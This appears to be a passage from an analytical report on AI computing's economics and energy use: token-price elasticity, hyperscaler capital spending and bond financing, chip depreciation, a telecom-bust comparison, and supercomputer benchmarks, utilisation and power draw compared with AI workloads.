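Demand looks weaker in spending data from 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports figures from Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and bill-paying software. The price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to 68 cents. The most capable models' share of use dropped from 53% in early August to 45% by September. The top 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

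Use can grow while spending falls. From the start of August, the price businesses paid per token fell 22% for Anthropic's models and 38% for OpenAI's. If the top spenders' prices fell by an amount within that range, they got 15% to 45% more tokens per employee for 10% less money. That implies an elasticity of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, if nothing else changed. But prices fell partly because some customers moved to smaller models, whose tokens probably take less computing. Computing may therefore have grown less than the token count, or even shrunk.

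The other sign of weakening is an index from the data company Silicon Data. Rogelberg cites it as evidence that spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Roytburg cites a June note in which the trading firm Citadel Securities reported that the index had started to fall, and treats the index as a measure similar to Ramp's price per token. If the index tracks the average price paid, its earlier doubling would mean that firms had moved to more expensive models, not necessarily that they had used more tokens. Until it is clear what the index measures, it is weak evidence for either side.

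Several firms now limit what they spend on AI. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month, according to Rogelberg. Like a laboratory with a fixed budget, a firm that always spends up to its cap responds to cheaper tokens with an elasticity of exactly 1.

| Data from | What the price cut applied to | Implied elasticity | Main problem as a guide to AI computing |
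|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | One host of an open model | 1.1 | Captures switching between hosts |
| OpenRouter | Luna | 1.1–1.2 | Customers came from other models |
| OpenRouter | Terra | 1.8–1.9 | Customers came from other models |
| Hull and Sattath | Cloud servers, three studies | 0.5–1.2 | Ordinary servers, not AI |
| Rogelberg, from Bain | All tokens, 2025 | 2.5 | Includes growth unrelated to price |
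| Roytburg, from Ramp | Top spenders, August 2026 | 0.6–0.8 | One month and a rough price range |

The estimates above and below 1 both have serious flaws, and most of the flaws in the high ones make them too high. The elasticity of total AI use over a few weeks or months is therefore probably below 1. The elasticity over several years remains uncertain.

### Is demand for AI close to unlimited?

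Investors have put enormous sums into data centres on the premise that AI demand responds strongly to cheaper computing. Roytburg explains the "two exponentials" that Jensen Huang of Nvidia describes: models need more computing as they grow more complex, and more people and agents use them. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks the Jevons paradox also applies to tokens, because companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents and automating more work, so that total spending rises.

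Zhang and Zhang (2026) formalize this argument in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*. In their model, developers respond to lower prices by redesigning their products to use longer reasoning, larger memories and more tools, so each product needs more computing. Demand for computing is therefore "super-elastic", meaning that an efficiency gain raises both total use and the industry's revenue. A calibrated simulation produces the same outcome, but they say it adds no mechanism beyond those in the theory, so it isn't independent evidence that real developers behave this way. The assumption about redesign is testable. Bain's observation that agents use more tokens per request is consistent with it, though price may not be the reason.

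Companies that sell computing also point to orders they can't fill. In *There's not enough AI*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, on the "striking" demand the company already has for 2028, and Huang on cloud chips being sold out. Unfilled orders show that buyers want more than sellers can supply at today's price, but not how much more buyers would want at half the price, which is what elasticity measures.

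Current usage gives some support to the case for saturation. Demirer and colleagues found that, in December 2025, 90% of tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on the capability index, when the best scored above 0.7. Programmers used the most capable models, while people translating text used much weaker ones and paid about 17 cents per million input tokens. People who are already satisfied with a translation gain little from a better model. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured capability, but they still had only about a quarter of the use at the end of 2025. Tunguz (2025) interprets this as weak price elasticity, but customers may prefer closed models for other reasons, such as privacy, support or qualities that benchmarks miss.

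Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, calls the falling prices a "crack in the AI thesis". He says companies now set defaults that steer employees away from the most expensive models, because mid-tier models are good enough and much cheaper. This limits how much quality people will pay for, rather than how many tasks they will give to AI. Firms could keep adding tasks at the lower price for years.

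Epoch AI raises the question of whether there is enough work for AI agents. It says in an October 2026 headline that the computing now under construction could support more agents than the United States has workers. A November analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general. If demand at a given price stayed constant and the elasticity were 1, sellers would have to cut prices 4.6-fold to fill 4.6 times the capacity. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would have to cut prices 21-fold, and their revenue would fall by almost 80%. Demand is growing, so prices shouldn't fall that far. But if capacity keeps growing at this rate and operators keep it busy, steeply falling rather than stable prices would suggest that demand is running short.

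Demand for AI could level off for some buyers and grow without limit for others. A translation service may need only so many tokens, while a company that uses AI to do research may always find another experiment to run. Total electricity use would then depend on how quickly spending shifts from translation services to research companies, so an elasticity measured on today's mix of customers would not predict it.

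### What would separate the short run from the long run?

In the short run, a customer can switch models or send more requests through existing software. Over several years, it can redesign its products, reorganise its staff and find uses that weren't worth the cost before. Measuring that slower response requires a lasting price cut and data on the same customers long after it.

Luna's price cut could help measure the long-run response, since its list price stayed 80% below launch after OpenRouter's offer ended. OpenRouter could compare customers who tried Luna or Terra during the offer with similar customers who didn't, tracking their total tokens across all models for a year or two. Counting all models would avoid mistaking most switching between models for new demand. If the first group's total use jumped in August 2026 and then grew no faster than the other group's, the long-run response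 would be no larger than the short-run one. If the gap kept widening while prices stayed the same, the long-run elasticity would be higher. Customers who chose to try the discount may already have been planning to expand, so offering it to a random group would give a better test than a public offer.

The data would also have to include computing, not just tokens. A firm that moves from Sol to Luna may double its tokens and halve its electricity use, while another may use the same number of tokens but move to a much larger model. Sellers know how many chip-hours each customer uses but don't publish the figures. Zhu recommends measuring tokens per task every month, which would at least show whether cheaper tokens lead to longer answers.

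Exchange rates offer a way to measure how the whole market responds to price. AI companies usually set their prices in dollars, so when a country's currency loses value, every dollar-priced model becomes more expensive there at once. Customers can't avoid the increase by switching to another American model, and the cause usually has nothing to do with AI. A currency that stays weak for years would show the long-run response. But a large devaluation often comes with a recession, which would also cut AI use, so the comparison would need countries whose currencies moved while their economies stayed steady.

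## What changes when investors pay for the machines?

Weak customer demand would not immediately slow the building of AI data centres, because customers no longer cover the whole cost. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment). Their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in after day-to-day costs, was $542.9 billion. According to *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026), capital expenditure had not exceeded operating cash flow before in data going back to 2011. The cash flow was a record, 29% higher than a year earlier, but capital expenditure had doubled. The spending total includes some items unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

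### Where the money comes from

AI companies combine several sources of money, and each differs from the sum that a legislature grants a laboratory every year.

| Source | How it works | Difference from an annual appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | The company spends what its existing businesses earn | It grows with sales, and managers need nobody's approval to spend it |
| Bonds | Investors lend to the whole company for a fixed term | The company gets years of future income at once, and owes it back even if AI earns little |
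| Share sales | Investors buy part of the company | The company never has to repay, but the share price decides how much it can raise |
| Leases | Another firm builds the data centre and rents it out | The tenant commits to ten years or more of rent |
| Project companies | A separate company borrows to build one site and repays from the tenant's rent | Lenders judge the tenant's credit and the contract |
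| Loans secured on chips | The lender can seize the chips if the borrower stops paying | The security loses value when better chips appear |

Bonds have grown fastest. The five companies had sold over $370.7 billion of them by 4 November, about a fifth of all the bonds that American companies with good credit ratings sold in 2026, according to LSEG data in The Standard. The rating agency Fitch counts only $277 billion up to 11 November, probably because it includes a narrower set of bonds. It counts $108 billion for 2025 and under $50 billion a year before that, according to *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a German summary of its research.

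On either count, the companies borrowed many times the $14 billion gap between their spending and their cash flow. Some of the money has other uses. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds around the start of November and listed acquisitions, share buybacks and repaying old debt as possible uses, along with capital expenditure (ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026)). Companies also borrow ahead of future building.

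Chip makers now help fund their customers. Meta plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares, and Globes (2026) reports that Nvidia will buy $3 billion of them and AMD $1 billion. Broadcom lent Anthropic $42 billion, partly for Broadcom's chips, according to ServerNews. A fall in AI revenue would therefore cost some suppliers both sales and money they had lent or invested.

Much of what the hyperscalers owe is not counted in their debt. The rating agency Moody's put the five companies' adjusted debt at about $770 billion in mid-2026, and found another $2.8 trillion of commitments that this figure mostly excludes. Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027* (2026) reports that about $1 trillion of the commitments are data-centre leases that have not begun. Mark Habib of S&P, another rating agency, said in October that hyperscalers sometimes effectively guarantee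 a large development or back a smaller AI company without disclosing it. S&P has no estimate of the total, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026).

### Growth that no appropriation has matched

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect combined capital expenditure of more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Prices of flagship government machines would take 18 years to triple at their long-run growth rate, and even the tripling from Summit to Frontier took about four years.

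The absolute sums differ even more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the same four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, they spend as much as the Department of Energy's entire 2020 request for scientific computing about every ten hours.

They can also change their plans within months, without waiting for an annual budget. In January they expected to spend about $640 billion in 2026, and by July they had raised that to $720–745 billion. The top of that range fell to $740 billion in October because other firms were late in delivering data-centre capacity to Microsoft, which was then short of finished buildings rather than money.

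Moody's expects the five companies and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Analysts' forecasts for the five alone add up to $1.13 trillion. JPMorgan expects total AI capital expenditure to reach $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). Fitch also expects a peak in 2027. If these forecasts are right, AI power capacity will keep growing after 2027, but the yearly additions will mostly stay about the same size.

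The amount of money investors provide, unlike a fixed budget, depends on the chips. If investors expect better chips to bring more customers and higher profits, they provide more money, and total power use rises even though each calculation needs less power. They can also conclude that AI will need fewer chips. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model it had trained cheaply, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. The hyperscalers still raised their spending that year.

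### What weaker borrowers pay

Investors treat borrowers very differently. The table shows what several companies paid, or would have had to pay, to borrow in the autumn of 2026. Figures for the first two come from Globes, and Meta's come from Fitch, as reported in *KI-Anleihen*. The rest come from Bloomberg reports carried by The Business Times (*CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*) and 世界新聞網 (*需求強 CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*).

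| Borrower | Type of borrowing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Bond due in 2066 | 1.05 percentage points above US government bonds |
| Alphabet | 40-year bond | About 1.33 points above |
| Meta | Bond due in 2056 | 2.2 points above |
| CoreWeave | Six-year loan secured on chips that serve Meta | 3 points above a benchmark rate, or about 7% in all |
| CoreWeave | Unsecured bond due in 2031 | 18% yield in late November |

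CoreWeave could borrow at 7% while its own bonds yielded 18% because the loan depends on Meta's credit. According to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*, CoreWeave sets up a separate company, which borrows the money and pledges the chips that will work under Meta's contract. Meta's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loan. Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the $4.35 billion loan. Companies with weak credit can borrow this cheaply only while companies with strong credit sign contracts with them.

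Having Meta as the customer doesn't remove all the risk. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a review of the company's filed contracts, notes that a customer has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers. Lenders also treat customers differently. One earlier loan covered 90% of the value of one class of contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% of another, reportedly OpenAI's.

Oracle borrows on better terms than CoreWeave but on worse ones than the other hyperscalers. The price of insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years reached a record 3.25% a year in October, and later 3.56%. CoreWeave's reached 13.14%, according to a second German article titled *KI-Anleihen* (2026). The yearly price is roughly the yearly chance of default times the share of the debt lenders would lose. If they would lose 60%, the usual assumption, these prices imply about a 26% chance that Oracle defaults within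 five years and a 71% chance that CoreWeave does. These figures overstate the risk because sellers of insurance charge extra for taking it on. CoreWeave's price also fell by more than two points in early December.

Interest rates matter far more to the cost of AI computing than electricity prices do. Raising the rate on a six-year loan with equal yearly payments from 7% to 18% raises each payment by 36%. Servers are about 60% of the cost of Epoch AI's typical site, so the site's total cost would rise by about a fifth. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by 7%.

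### How abruptly could spending fall?

A complete stop in bond and share sales would not by itself make the five hyperscalers spend less than they did in 2026. At the pace of the first nine months, their operating cash flow is about $724 billion a year. If it grows 29% again, it will reach about $930 billion in 2027. That is about $200 billion less than analysts expect them to spend that year, but well above the $772 billion expected for 2026. Spending all of it would leave nothing for dividends or for debts that fall due.

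Some companies have much less room than the group average. Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter, when its operations generated $42.4 billion. S&P lowered the outlook for Meta's credit rating and expects the company to run $71 billion short of cash in 2027, about a third of its expected capital expenditure. S&P forecasts a shortfall at each of the five and at SpaceX in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Those companies would have to cut spending quickly if lenders withdrew. Selling shares is an unreliable substitute for borrowing, because the price tends to fall when the company needs the money. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies that includes most of the hyperscalers, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion of value in October alone, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026).

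A fall in operating cash flow or a decision by managers that AI isn't paying off would do more damage. Teleborsa's *Fitch* (2026) reports the agency's concern that frontier laboratories have lost some of their power to set prices, which raises doubts about whether investment can stay this high. Weakening spending on tokens in 2026 raises the same doubts.

OpenAI matters here because other companies have borrowed to build for it, and it has no large older business to support it. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. The totals cover different periods, but they average roughly $175 billion and $120 billion a year.

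In December 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20% below its target for the quarter. *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, an article on the German site aktiencheck, reports that AI shares then fell and that CoreWeave, which depends on OpenAI for much of its order book, lost nearly 8%. Axios had put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion in September, so either one of the reports is wrong or they measure different things.

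Even a severe cut in spending would slow the growth of AI's power capacity rather than reverse it. The power needed by the world's AI chips rose about 2.2-fold in 2025. If that growth rate had held for several years and continued next year, and chips lasted five years, the chips retired next year would need only 2% as much power as the new ones. Halving next year's purchases would still leave capacity growing by nearly 60%, and purchases would have to fall by about 98% before capacity shrank. Electricity use could fall sooner if owners left chips idle.

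### The telecom bust

The American telecom industry collapsed in this way around 2001. After a 1996 law opened the industry to more competition, companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre across the country and under the oceans. Many investors believed that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, which would be more than twelvefold growth a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that traffic roughly doubled each year.

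Greater efficiency made the fibre surplus worse. Engineers learned to send many colours of light down a single fibre, each carrying its own stream of data. Existing fibre could then carry far more traffic, so carriers needed less new fibre than they had planned for. Competition also pushed prices down faster than traffic grew.

These invented figures show how a network can go bankrupt even as its traffic grows. Suppose a carrier earns $100 million a year, spends $30 million on operations and owes $50 million in debt payments, leaving $20 million. The next year its traffic doubles but the price falls 70%, so its revenue falls to $60 million. Operations and debt payments still cost $80 million, so the carrier can't pay its lenders in full.

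Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 and WorldCom in July, though accounting fraud also contributed to WorldCom's collapse. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel, which had lent to their customers, lost the loans and the orders. Capital spending by American telecom companies roughly halved between 2000 and 2003. Traffic kept growing because new owners bought the networks cheaply and kept them running.

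AI data centres would probably also keep running if their first owners failed. A buyer who gets a site for a fraction of its cost can sell computing at any price that covers electricity and staff. So a collapse in AI revenue might stop new construction while existing sites kept drawing power, perhaps with more customers than before.

Unlike most of the fibre companies, today's largest builders have enormous profits from older businesses. Buyers also want more AI computing than sellers can supply at current prices, and Moody's expects no weakening of demand in 2027. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, so owners of unused chips would have to find customers quickly or take the loss. Unused fibre can stay in the ground for decades, without electricity, until traffic catches up.

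### What a new chip does to old loans

Unlike a laboratory that owns an ageing supercomputer, a company that borrowed against its chips has a lender who worries about their resale value. Suppose a loan covers 90% of the price of the chips and the borrower repays it in equal instalments over six years. After two years, the borrower still owes 60% of the original price. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per dollar improved 1.36× a year, so by then new chips would provide the same computing for 54% of the original price. A buyer would pay perhaps two thirds of that for chips with four of their six years left, or 36% of the original price. If the borrower stopped paying, selling the chips would leave the lender well short of the 60% it was owed.

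A shortage of chips would keep resale prices higher, and a sudden improvement in chips would lower them. In either case, a contract with Meta protects the lender much better than the chips do. The contract moves the loss to Meta, which has to keep paying for the old chips after better ones arrive. Meta then has a reason to keep running the old chips, because using them costs little beyond the fees it already owes.

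Whether an owner replaces its chips early also depends on power. Consider a site that already uses its whole connection. In Epoch AI's model it costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt, of which servers are about $5.1 million. Let g be the computing that new chips do per megawatt compared with the old ones, and p the current price of computing compared with the price when the owner bought the old ones, which just covered the site's costs. If new servers cost the same per megawatt, replacing chips that still work pays when

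p × (g − 1) > 0.6

because the extra revenue then exceeds the cost of the new servers. If computing is so scarce that its price hasn't fallen, p is 1 and the new chips need to do 1.6 times as much. If its price has fallen in step with the improvement, they need to do 2.5 times as much. With efficiency growing 1.34× a year, as Pilz and colleagues found, those thresholds take about 1.6 and 3.1 years to reach. The calculation ignores lost time during the replacement and anything the owner gets for the old chips. An owner with spare power elsewhere would do better to add the new chips and keep the old ones running.

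### How long do AI chips keep their value?

Companies record the cost of a chip as depreciation over its expected life. A $100 billion purchase lowers annual profit by about $33 billion if the chips are expected to last three years, but by about $17 billion if they are expected to last six. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, accused the large technology companies of depreciating chips over too many years, arguing that Nvidia releases new products every two or three years. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that chips it released in 2020 were still heavily used.

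The hyperscalers disagree about how long servers stay useful. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate for its own servers to five and a half. Depreciation is already rising quickly. Meta's charge for servers and network equipment rose 54% in the first nine months of 2026, to $14.34 billion, and it had another $89.5 billion of assets under construction, which will add to the charge once they are in use.

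Burry and Nvidia could both be right, because a chip can be worth running long after its rent has become too low to pay back the purchase price. Investors would then lose money on chips that kept using power.

Most of the debt will outlast the chips. About 61% of the hyperscaler bonds sold in 2026 run for more than seven years, and 28% for more than 20. Leases can be long too. CoreWeave rents sites from the data-centre company Core Scientific under a 12-year contract, long enough for two or more generations of chips. Companies also commit to particular hardware when they order it, and according to Key4biz they have already reserved nearly all the memory that manufacturers will make for AI systems in 2027 and 2028. A much more efficient chip would therefore reach many sites late. A tenant with years left on its lease would then have good reason to fill the building with the new chips instead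 of leaving part of the power unused.

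## Do AI's workloads and utilisation make it respond differently?

New chips give their owners more computing only if the owners' programs can use the extra speed and they have enough work to keep the chips busy. Scientific programs often leave a fast processor waiting for data, and government laboratories fill their machines by giving computing time away. AI firms mostly run programs that suit the newest chips, but they need revenue or investors to pay for every hour of computing.

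### What do Linpack and HPCG measure?

Linpack suits modern processors because it does a lot of arithmetic on each number it reads from memory. A system of n equations has n² numbers in its matrix and takes about ⅔n³ operations to solve, so the processor reuses each number many times. Most simulations of physical systems do much less arithmetic on each number. A program that models an ocean, for example, divides it into cells, and each cell interacts only with its neighbours, so nearly every number in the matrix is zero. The processor does one multiplication and one addition with each nonzero number and then has to fetch another.

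The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) benchmark imitates this second pattern. *Toward a new metric for ranking high performance computing systems* (2013) proposed it because Linpack had become a less reliable guide to how fast important scientific programs run. According to HPCG Benchmark's *HPCG, HPL, STREAMS*, HPCG's arithmetic and memory traffic both grow in proportion to problem size, so memory speed strongly affects the score.

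A rough calculation shows how strongly memory speed limits Frontier on sparse matrices. Each of its GPUs has a theoretical peak of about 55 trillion 64-bit operations a second and can read about 3.2 trillion bytes a second from its memory. Each number in a sparse matrix takes 8 bytes, plus about 4 bytes to record its position, and is used in two operations. The memory can therefore supply data for about 530 billion operations a second, or about 1% of the peak. Frontier's HPCG score is 0.7% of its peak, so memory speed explains most of the gap between the two.

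The table compares five machines, using scores from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) and the Linpack speed and power from TOP500 (2026).

| Machine | HPCG speed (petaflops) | HPCG as share of Linpack | Linpack gigaflops per watt | HPCG gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku (2020) | 16.0 | 3.6% | 14.8 | 0.54 |
| Frontier | 14.1 | 1.0% | 55.0 | 0.57 |
| Aurora | 5.6 | 0.6% | 26.2 | 0.15 |
| El Capitan | 17.4 | 1.0% | 60.9 | 0.59 |
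| LineShine | 22.0 | 1.0% | 52.1 | 0.52 |

LineShine is 3.5 times as efficient as Fugaku on Linpack, but no more efficient on HPCG, which it runs 37% faster while drawing 41% more power. For programs limited by memory, then, six years of better processors barely improved performance per watt, and the extra speed came from extra power. Part of the growth in the laboratories' electricity use may have had little to do with using efficiency gains to do more computing, because efficiency improved little for some of their work.

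The last column is approximate because it divides HPCG speed by the power each machine drew during Linpack, and processors draw less power while waiting for memory. Fugaku has unusually fast memory, so it is a demanding baseline. Most real programs fall somewhere between the two benchmarks.

### AI arithmetic

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. The chip reuses each number many times, as it does in Linpack, but the numbers are much shorter. The mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP is closer to AI training. The machine solves the same kind of equations as in Linpack, but does most of the arithmetic with short numbers and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy.

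El Capitan runs 9.2 times as fast on this low-precision test as on Linpack, while LineShine runs only 3.6 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*. Jon Peddie Research attributes the difference to LineShine's lack of dedicated low-precision hardware. If each machine draws the same power on both tests, El Capitan is three times as efficient as LineShine on the low-precision test but only 1.17 times as efficient on Linpack, so the energy a new chip saves depends heavily on the workload.

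AI firms have gained efficiency by using shorter numbers, which most simulations can't do. Pilz and colleagues note that AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic between 2019 and 2025, and partly to 8-bit. Halving the length of the numbers lets a chip do roughly twice as many operations on the same power, so the cost and energy of each operation fall together. In the demand model above, electricity use then rises if the elasticity is greater than 1. These gains will eventually end, because an AI model loses accuracy if its numbers are too short.

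Serving users is less like Linpack. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) distinguishes prefill, a compute-intensive phase when the model reads the user's text, from decode, a lower-power phase when it writes the answer. During decode, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every new token. An operator can answer many users at once so that they share each read, but past a certain point this makes everyone wait longer.

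AI and science therefore both benefit from faster memory. CHIE-4, a Japanese machine that SoftBank built from Nvidia's B200 AI chips, reaches 2.8% of its Linpack speed on HPCG, nearly three times LineShine's share.

### Who fills the machines?

Scientists can use Frontier at Oak Ridge free of charge for open research. They submit proposals, reviewers choose among them, and each successful project receives an allocation of node-hours and a place in the queue. In 2024, the largest programme, INCITE, used 63% of the hours that went to the three main programmes, ALCC used 27%, and the facility's director gave out the remaining 10% (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025, *2024 OLCF Operational Assessment Report*). INCITE projects that end in December can keep running through January, which keeps the machine busy while new projects start.

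Jobs occupied 86.7% of the available node-hours on Frontier that year and 73.3% on Summit, which was in its final year. Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne, reached 94.7% (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, 2025).

An occupied node isn't always doing useful work. The Frontier supercomputer has about one failure per 50,000 node-hours, so a job using the whole machine would fail roughly every five hours. Programs regularly pause to save their progress in case of failure. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (Graziani, Lusch and Messer, 2026) models the time lost to saving, failing and restarting, using the sizes and lengths of 331,640 jobs from 2024. It estimates that 95.7% of occupied node-hours go to science if every user saves at the best interval, and 91.4% if nobody saves before the end of a job. The model leaves out programs that hang, so the real figures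 are probably lower.

AI firms publish much less about utilisation. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its main training run, on about 16,000 GPUs, spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. The chips reached 38% to 43% of their theoretical 16-bit speed. Linpack reaches 80% of peak on LineShine and 51% on Aurora, while HPCG reaches at most 3% on any of the five machines in the table. Training thus uses a chip's arithmetic far more fully than memory-limited science does, so faster arithmetic helps AI more.

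A laboratory's queue stays full whatever computing costs, because its users pay nothing. Cheaper chips therefore can't attract more work by lowering the price, and they affect the laboratory's electricity use only by changing what it buys next.

An AI firm has to find work for its chips, but once it owns them it has a strong reason to keep them running. Selling an extra hour is worthwhile at any price that covers electricity, which is roughly 7% of the full cost, and a little for staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered half-price processing to customers who can wait up to a day for an answer, which helps to fill quiet hours. Lower prices can therefore raise electricity use at an AI site without any expansion, whereas the Frontier supercomputer has few empty hours left to fill.

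### Average power and peak power

Brewer, Wojda and colleagues (2024), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale*, give Frontier's power as 7.4 MW when idle, 21.3 MW during Linpack and 27.4 MW at its peak. To estimate its normal power use, they replayed 183 days of the machine's records in a simulator that had come within 5% of the measured power in tests. The average was 16.9 MW, 62% of the peak. At the electricity price in Epoch AI's model, that costs about $12 million a year, a fifth less than if Frontier always drew its Linpack power.

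Summit's average power draw was even lower, at 5 to 6 MW, according to *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026). With cooling, that is roughly half the 13 MW peak that Pilz and colleagues give for the facility.

*Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale* (2024) covers three months of GPU power data from Frontier. Many jobs ran at low power because something other than the GPU's arithmetic limited them, and few ran near maximum power. Waiting for data explains much of this.

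AI training comes closer to its power limit. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which Patel and colleagues found that training leaves only about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, because thousands of chips work in step. Inference leaves about 21%. The margin for training can be larger. In another study the paper cites, a server with Nvidia H100 chips peaked 18% below its rated power during training. These figures describe peak power. For average power, Epoch AI assumes rather than measures 71% of the rated level, which is not far above Frontier's 62%.

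Training and inference also vary over different periods. A training run may draw a steady average amount of power for weeks, though its power swings within seconds as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Inference varies over the day because users send fewer requests at night.

Operators can use the spare 21%. Patel and colleagues designed a system that slows inference chips briefly when a site nears its limit, and they estimate that the owner could then install about 30% more servers on the same power supply. Here too, the owner turns an efficiency improvement into more computing, and average electricity use rises although the grid connection stays the same.

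A fall in demand, however, would not cut electricity use in proportion. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) cites earlier measurements showing that GPUs stay at high power even when they do little visible work. Frontier draws 27% of its peak power when idle. If its power rose evenly with its load, halving the work of a fully loaded machine would reduce its power by only 36%. An AI firm that lost half its customers could save more electricity by switching servers off, but it would need time to restart them when demand returned.

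### One machine or a fleet?

The supercomputer record follows the single largest machine, but even that machine mostly runs small jobs. In Brewer and colleagues' data, the average job on Frontier used 268 of its 9,472 nodes, less than 3%, and ran for 39 minutes. Several smaller machines could have handled most of these jobs.

The Department of Energy wants one large machine for the jobs that can't run elsewhere. In 2024 it required at least 35% of Frontier's node-hours to go to jobs using a fifth of the machine or more, and Oak Ridge gives such jobs priority in the queue. Many large simulations are hard to divide between sites, because neighbouring cells have to exchange results at every step. If a node fails, the simulation loses the part of the ocean or aircraft wing that node was computing, and the program has to go back to its last saved state.

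When a node fails during AI training, the run loses only an inessential part of one training step, according to Graziani and colleagues. This tolerance makes it easier to spread training over several campuses, though slow links between them are still a problem. Inference is even easier to divide because users' questions don't depend on one another, so a company can answer them in different cities.

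AI's footprint therefore depends on the whole fleet of machines. Companies' share of the AI computing in Pilz and colleagues' dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. In those years they built larger machines, and many more of them, to serve a growing number of users. Tom's Hardware reports that the world's stock exceeds 15 million H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2's expected 1.1 million would be at most about 7% of it.

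If a company with ten 100 MW sites builds ten more because chips get cheaper, its electricity use doubles but the record for the largest site stays the same. A forecast based on record holders would miss the whole response. This problem doesn't arise with Oak Ridge's government supercomputers, because the lab runs one flagship at a time, apart from short overlaps.

A fleet also benefits more slowly from better chips, because AI firms often keep old chips running beside new ones. But a firm can give the hardest work to its most efficient site and use its oldest chips only at busy times.

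### Which new chips suit which work?

Most AI computing runs on GPUs or on similar digital chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves. Several other designs are meant to reduce the energy or time spent moving data.

| Design | How it works | Work that suits it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer-scale | One processor fills a whole silicon wafer, with memory beside each small core | Fast answers from language models, and some simulations | The wafer's own memory is small, so a large model needs many wafers |
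| Digital in-memory | Arithmetic units sit inside or next to the memory | Decode, and other work limited by memory | Little memory per chip |
| Analogue in-memory | Memory cells store the model's parameters as electrical conductance, and the currents through them add up to the answer | Inference with a model that rarely changes | Noise, low precision and slow rewriting of the cells |
| Optical | Light performs the multiplication | Large matrix multiplications at low precision | Converting signals between light and electricity takes energy |

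The simulations that fill Frontier need 64-bit accuracy and often use sparse matrices, so analogue and optical chips suit them poorly. A laboratory could use these chips for its AI work, or for a rough first answer that a conventional processor then corrects. Wafer-scale chips may suit some simulations better because their memory is fast, but Cerebras, their main maker, designed its chips for 16-bit and 32-bit numbers.

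Even for AI, a better multiplier saves a smaller share of a chip's energy than its maker's headline figure. If arithmetic takes 40% of the energy and moving data takes the rest, a device that does the arithmetic with a tenth of the energy cuts the total by only 36%. An analogue device would save less than that, because converting signals to and from digital form also takes energy.

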